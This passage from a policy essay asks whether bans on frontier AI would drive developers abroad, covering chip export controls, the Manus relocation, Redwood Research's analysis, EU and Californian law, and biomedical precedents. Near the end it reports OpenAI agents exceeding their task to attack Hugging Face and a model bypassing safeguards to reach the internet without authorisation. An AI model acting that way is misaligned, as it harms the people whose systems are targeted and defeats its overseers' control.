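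Local opposition in the United States could push more data centre construction abroad. Some counties have already stopped new ones, and some states are considering moratoriums. But a developer turned away by one county can try another, so such bans would have to become very common before developers moved much training overseas.

Developers also have good reasons to stay away from the Gulf. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Iran's state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. A developer that moved to the Gulf to escape its own government's control would also come under the host government's control. Brookings warns that a host government could use its laws to demand data or change how a centre operates, and could gain leverage over the United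 States if enough American computing depended on it.

### Manus and its move to Singapore

Manus did move its legal seat, but it isn't a frontier developer because it trains no model of its own. It sells an AI agent, which is software that carries out tasks such as booking travel. The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) explains that the agent runs on Western companies' models. Because Manus had no training cluster, it only had to relocate people and code.

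Manus started in China and in May 2025 raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. In July it closed its Chinese offices and laid off dozens of people, then moved its operations to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to Reuters' *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. By registering there, its parent company avoided both American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. This was regulatory arbitrage, but the rules concerned money and technology transfer, not AI safety. Enough Chinese start-ups have done something similar that the practice has a name, "Singapore washing".

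Meta bought Manus in December 2025 for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry announced an investigation within days. In March, regulators summoned the two co-founders to Beijing for talks and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April the state planning agency ordered the companies to undo the sale. According to the AsiaOne commentary *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall*, this would probably be difficult because Manus's staff had already moved into Meta's Singapore offices, and officials had limited leverage over Meta because its apps don't operate in China.

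The order still worked. By August, Tencent and other original shareholders were buying Manus back from Meta (Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026)), and on 1 September Manus announced that it was independent again. It has since raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. It is also hiring people to develop products for the Chinese market, according to the state-run Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound*.

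But China reversed the sale without bringing the company back to China. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) still describes Manus as based in Singapore, and its founders appeared at a product launch there in September. China's hold over the two founders probably mattered most, though the Chinese investors may have made the separation easier. Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer in Singapore, expects other Chinese companies to keep moving there, but thinks they may have to show that their management, research and data have really left China.

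### Staff and models

China could hold the founders of Manus because they had gone to Beijing when summoned, but it could not order back the employees already in Singapore. The United States would find it even harder to stop engineers from leaving, since it has no general power to forbid citizens from taking jobs in Paris or London. People also don't always need to cross a border to build a rival company. The founders of Mistral, a French developer, had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta but were already in Paris.

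Models are the easiest to move, because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The Wire China's *Surrounding American AI from the South* (2026) reports that American models' share of downloads from platforms such as Hugging Face fell from 60% to 16% in four years, mainly because of cheap Chinese alternatives. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Still, developers in Indonesia and Malaysia are building on Chinese models without any Chinese developer having to move there.

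Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their closed models on their own servers, so the weights can leave only if the company sends them or someone steals them. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. The November 2026 rule formally cancelled that control along with the rest.

### Redwood's case that American developers can't leave

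Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. Redwood, an AI safety non-profit, considers a company that wants to escape the government's power altogether, perhaps because of strict safety rules or a dispute with the administration. Moving only its legal seat wouldn't be enough, because if the company still rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft in the United States, the government could enforce its rules through those suppliers. To be independent, the company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

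The argument is strongest on chips. Taking a controlled chip out of the country counts as an export even if the company that owns it doesn't sell it, and the president can tighten the controls without asking Congress. Smugglers usually get a few thousand chips out at a time, but a frontier company would need to move millions. Moving even one million in batches of 3,000 would take more than 300 shipments from data centres that the government could easily watch.

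The company could abandon its American chips and buy new ones abroad. Redwood expects the government to block that too, by threatening to cut off American equipment and software to any chip manufacturer that supplied the company. The November 2026 rule makes this more plausible because it shows that BIS is now trying to control who uses a chip years after it has left the country, although the rule was aimed at China and its legal basis is uncertain.

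The second legal tool Redwood describes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if he first identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. An American company moving to Canada is not an obvious foreign threat, but Redwood thinks powerful AI outside American control would probably count, because presidents have interpreted the phrase broadly. It also argues that a recent court ruling against President Trump's tariffs under the same act doesn't apply to a freeze, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction.

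The company would have a legal argument, however, because the act exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges blocked orders against the video app TikTok partly on that ground, and a developer could argue that model weights are information too. Redwood describes moving the company's intellectual property as illegal, but the government has cancelled the Diffusion Rule's control on closed weights and might now need a new order to make such a move illegal. A lawsuit over that order could take years, and a company racing its competitors can't wait that long with its accounts frozen.

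Banks are a more reliable barrier to moving than the law on model weights. A developer under American sanctions would lose its American bank accounts and investors. Few large banks elsewhere would accept it as a customer, because nearly all of them want to do business in the United States. The American government has used this pressure before to make European companies follow its sanctions on Iran. A Gulf sovereign fund might replace the American investors, but the developer would still need a bank to pay salaries and buy equipment.

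Redwood accepts that individuals could leave with their own money, but doubts that their knowledge would be enough to compete with the companies that stayed. This is probably right for the first year or two. With more time, a group of senior researchers with a rich foreign backer could rebuild a good deal if they could get chips, which would depend on export controls.

### Whether Washington would want to stop them

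All of this assumes the government wants to keep the company. Redwood has good evidence that it generally does. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the Biden administration had also wanted to keep critical technology at home. Redwood compares a frontier developer leaving to Lockheed Martin, the weapons maker, announcing a move to Canada.

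The government's record on chips is less consistent. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended a presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip sales to China and introduced case-by-case review. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on remote access in a document that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Redwood replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while the country would gain almost nothing by letting a developer go. Washington can also stop chip sales later, but it couldn't easily bring back a developer that had left.

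That reply is convincing for a sudden exit to a rival country. It is less convincing for a move to an ally under a friendly administration, though Redwood expects the government to object there as well. The reason for leaving would matter too. If Congress banned a kind of training because it might endanger everyone, officials would have a strong motive to keep the company from doing it in another country. But a later president who disliked the ban and could not repeal it might be happy to see the company train in the Gulf, and the tools Redwood describes all depend on the executive choosing to use them.

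They would also be no help to a single state. A developer unhappy with a Californian law can move to Texas without exporting anything.

### Building abroad a little at a time

A developer could avoid a dramatic exit by adding data centres overseas for several years until it no longer needed the American ones. The evidence so far is against Redwood's prediction that this would also cause a backlash. The Trump administration announced the Gulf agreements itself. The Diffusion Rule would have made companies keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but that requirement is gone. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to BIS each month.

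The gradual route could still fail at the last step. If an American developer built a large centre in Malaysia and then moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would lose that exemption, and its suppliers would need a licence to send it more chips. American controls would still apply to the chips it already had. Building overseas therefore gradually reduces the problem of moving a million chips, but the company would still need American permission to replace them, and frontier developers replace their chips often.

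It could, however, let a company escape a narrower restriction. If a law banned certain training runs on American soil but did not cover American companies' runs elsewhere, a developer with a finished data centre in Abu Dhabi could start the run there without moving its headquarters or smuggling anything. Congress could prevent this by writing the law to cover American companies wherever they train, as Italy did when it banned its citizens from using surrogacy abroad.

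### Rules that follow the customer

None of the moves described so far was an attempt to escape a safety rule. However, companies have threatened to leave over regulation. Redwood points out that such threats are ineffective if the government can stop companies from leaving.

The best-known threat was to leave a market. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that moving would not help a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. The governor vetoed the bill the next month, so neither claim was tested.

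The kind of rule Wiener describes removes most of the reason to relocate. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Moving abroad doesn't exempt a company, so its remaining way to avoid the rules is to give up European customers, as in the game that Lancieri and colleagues describe.

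California passed a milder law, SB 53, in 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe their safety assessments when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law applies regardless of where a model was trained. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a large developer would lose by giving up its Californian customers, so the law is unlikely to drive any developer out.

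Enforcing either law depends on the company having assets or business in the jurisdiction that passed it. A Chinese developer with no office or paying customers in Europe can publish its model's weights online, and Europeans can download them. The AI Act may still apply, but a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets.

The more serious gap comes before a model reaches any customer. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. SB 53 goes a little further and requires large developers to tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, but it doesn't forbid them to train or use those models. A developer that trained a dangerous model in a third country and kept it for its own use, without doing business in Europe or California, would have no obligations under either law, even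 if the model could do harm in both places.

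## How far biomedicine is a guide to frontier AI

A developer that trains a dangerous model abroad for its own use resembles a laboratory altering a virus more than a fertility clinic, because it could harm people who are not its customers. But pathogen research is the case with the least evidence on whether banned work moves. The other five cases differ from AI in ways that could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate how readily AI development would move. Surrogacy moved easily because any country with a fertility clinic could host it, but very few countries could host a frontier developer. Cloning has not moved abroad partly because almost nobody wanted a clone, whereas companies and governments want AI very much.

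### Clinics and computing clusters

In about two years, Phnom Penh went from having no IVF laboratory to having a surrogacy trade large enough to ban. Preventive, one of the companies interested in editing embryos, has raised $30 million. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is about 2,700 times what Preventive has raised.

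John Zhang's team needed to send only one frozen embryo to Guadalajara, whereas Redwood estimates that a frontier developer leaving the United States would have to take millions of chips. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, cites a Goldman Sachs report that companies were due to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure within a few years, over three times what the Apollo moon programme cost in today's money. He also estimates that the computation used in the largest training run had grown 100 million times in a decade.

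Developers all want the same few kinds of chip, so a government that controls the supply can stop a project before it starts. The closest medical parallel is Israel's rule on insurance for kidney transplants abroad. But insurers lost little by obeying that rule, whereas Nvidia loses sales when it obeys limits on selling chips. The American government has mixed motives. In the week that its rule on remote access took effect, President Trump suggested in an interview that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced (HeadTopics, *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

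The US government wants to keep the AI industry in the country, which makes it hard for a developer to leave but also makes Congress less likely to pass a ban that a developer would want to escape. Frontier developers may have as little reason to leave as the American stem-cell clinics did. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) notes that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after the leading companies began asking for limits.

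### Profit, rivalry and copies

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own examples of restraint was that no single company could have captured much of the value of those technologies. That doubt is stronger now. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The valuation reflects expected profits and may turn out to be wrong, but investors never expected comparable profits from cloning.

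Restraint doesn't always conflict with a developer's financial interests. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks a slowdown would help developers financially, because each more capable model costs much more than the last. Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, though a broker also recommended them that day and they joined a major index. A company that would never stop alone might welcome a rule that also stopped its competitors.

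The fear that a rival state could overpower others by building frontier AI first has no real equivalent in medical cases such as surrogacy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei runs Anthropic, so he also stands to lose a lot from a pause, but many officials share his concern.

Military rivalry has led a government to break a biological norm before. Aguirre lists advanced bioweapons among the technologies that humanity has given up, along with human cloning, germline engineering and eugenics. But AI Impacts names Soviet bioweapons research as the best example of a government secretly doing something that most people consider unethical. Germline engineering is also an imperfect example, since He Jiankui's experiments led to the birth of three gene-edited children.

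AI is also easier to get from abroad than medical treatment. A patient who wants a banned treatment has to pay for flights and take time off work, and many give up. Someone in Milan can use a model running in Texas without leaving her desk. Remote access gives the customer's country some power over the seller, as the EU's rules show, but it also removes the inconvenience that made many medical bans more effective than their wording suggests.

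The treatments at Germany's XCell-Center ended when it closed, but closing a data centre doesn't delete copies of a model that someone has already published or stolen. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder, and UA.News reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal security weaknesses. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but a determined thief might have had many weaknesses to exploit before they were fixed.

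### Cheaper models and the leaders' head start

Only the newest models are enormously expensive to train. Aguirre estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10^25 operations. He added that a developer can need considerably less computation if it starts from an existing model or uses one to train its own.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today and that the cost halves every year. In five years it would cost about $31 million, roughly what Preventive has raised to work on embryos. By then the number of groups able to train it might be closer to the number of fertility companies, and surrogacy would be a much closer comparison. The cost could fall faster or slower than this, and the rate matters more to how long a ban stays effective than today's cost does.

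The lag between leading and following developers gives some indirect evidence. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile summary of his essay. He has reasons to stress a short lead, since he wants tighter chip controls and was describing his own company's six-week delay as a real sacrifice. But if he is roughly right, developers with fewer and worse chips can match what only the richest companies can do today in about a year. Many Chinese models are also free to download, so their abilities then spread well beyond the companies that trained them.

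China would not necessarily overtake the United States within a year of an American halt, because followers learn from leaders, partly by training their own models on a leading model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation as well as limits on chips. If the leaders stopped, the followers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too, though nobody knows by how much.

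Falling costs create a problem for any law that covers only frontier developers, like the one Amodei proposes. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the law stops covering last year's models that are still dangerous, but if it stays fixed, the law applies to more companies every year. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, already objects that Amodei's rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use. Axios points out that safety advocates worry about small models too, because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

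### How many failures a ban can survive

If a ban closes 95 of 100 similar stem-cell clinics, it prevents about 95% of the injuries, because each clinic can harm only its own patients. The same success rate might not be enough for AI if a single system could do worldwide harm. If 20 groups want to train such a system and a ban has an independent 95% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. With five groups it falls to about 23%, so keeping the number of capable groups small may do as much good as enforcing the ban strictly.

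A ban that eventually fails could still be worth having if researchers use the delay to learn how to control the later system and make it less dangerous. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The benefit depends on that work succeeding and on the ban delaying the developers who would otherwise be careless.

He also argues that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built or maliciously used AI. If that is right, one dangerous system need not be decisive, because stronger and safer ones could contain it. That is a reason to keep careful developers ahead, but a ban that only they obeyed would help less careful ones overtake them.

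Some people doubt that a single system could pose this kind of risk. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity or the internet. According to the essay, AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its deployment, which is slow because organisations have to change how they work and because safety rules already limit AI's use where mistakes could do serious harm. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

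On this view, AI's harms would be numerous and mostly local, like those of the stem-cell clinics, and ordinary regulation would catch them. The essay recommends making society more resilient to AI failures. It warns that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, whose harms would be familiar ones such as inequality.

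Slow adoption is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but it is less reassuring about a system that can act before anyone adopts it. In 2026 OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In September another internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Both incidents happened before any customer could use the model, which counts against the claim that risk comes mainly from deployment.

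Neither incident did harm on anything like a worldwide scale, so the doubters can reply that these were familiar security failures. But in September Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The world could recover even from that. The case for a ban that almost never fails depends on the possibility of something much worse, which nobody has observed.

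### Whether a shared norm is forming

Respected scientists mostly stayed away from human cloning, so the people announcing it were outsiders. In AI, the most respected researchers are building the technology. In 2024 Aguirre said that few people in the field shared his view that humans should not build machines smarter than themselves, although he said polls showed that most of the public did.

Researchers became much more willing to speak up in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. But none of them promised to stop anything, and their statement describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

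Their employers followed on 12 September, after Amodei called for slower progress. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. At the White House on 29 September, the companies signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. On 30 November Amodei asked Congress for independent audits, power to block dangerous models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and requiring companies to prove their safeguards before each further step.

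Some of this has already delayed the companies' work. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after the September incident. Meanwhile, Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

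The flu researchers of 2012 made a more definite commitment than the AI companies have, because they all agreed to stop the same experiments at the same time. Each AI company has chosen its own measures and dates, so none can point to a competitor that has broken an agreement.

A joint halt might also be illegal. Companies that agree to delay their products could be accused of running a cartel, whereas scientists who agree to stop an experiment are not fixing a market. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to UA.News. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump as other, more familiar obstacles.

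A norm is easier to keep if everyone can recognise a breach. China's law on edited embryos forbids a definite act, putting one in a womb. OpenAI suggests tracking intelligence by how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist admits that developers calculate this differently. Amodei leaves the thresholds to a future regulator.

Governments agree on less than the companies do. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping asked to coordinate with the United States to keep AI under human control. Trump said there that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports.

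The United States and China have still agreed to some cooperation on AI, but none of it limits what either country's companies may train. They plan a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expects them to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Bessent also said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

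The chip controls are America's best tool for keeping the number of capable developers small, but they make a wider agreement harder. A government that feels another country is holding back its AI development has less reason to limit that development itself. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November rule just before the two presidents met.

In the United Nations debate on cloning, governments agreed that cloning babies was wrong but not on what a treaty should cover. Similarly, almost everyone in AI says humans should stay in control, but they disagree about what that requires. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). Amodei wants to slow AI development, and Sacks says Amodei's plan would protect big companies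 from small ones. The lack of a cloning treaty did little harm because so few people were trying to clone babies, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

### The precedents each side should use

For now, the American stem-cell clinics are a better precedent than surrogacy for how a ban on frontier AI could fail. The clinics had eager customers and a regulator that hesitated for years, and when officials won in court, some states were already loosening their own rules. A ban on AI could fail in the same way without any company leaving the country. The comparison is limited, because the FDA faced thousands of clinics, while a regulator of frontier AI would have to watch only a few developers with very visible buildings. Surrogacy becomes the better precedent if training gets cheap enough for many countries to host it.

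The bird-flu moratorium is better evidence than cloning that restraint can work, because weak demand and technical failure explain much of what happened with cloning. The flu researchers knew how to do their experiments and stopped anyway. But they stopped only for a while, and they had no shareholders. AI developers also don't depend on journals and funders as the flu researchers did, because they can publish their own results and pay for their own research.

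Israel's transplant law is the best precedent for controlling AI through chips, because it shows that cutting off something essential can work even when people desperately want the result. But the law reduced only Israelis' trips abroad, and patients also had a growing chance of getting a kidney at home. Chip controls hurt China's developers now because they can't yet buy enough good chips at home, but Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to end that shortage.
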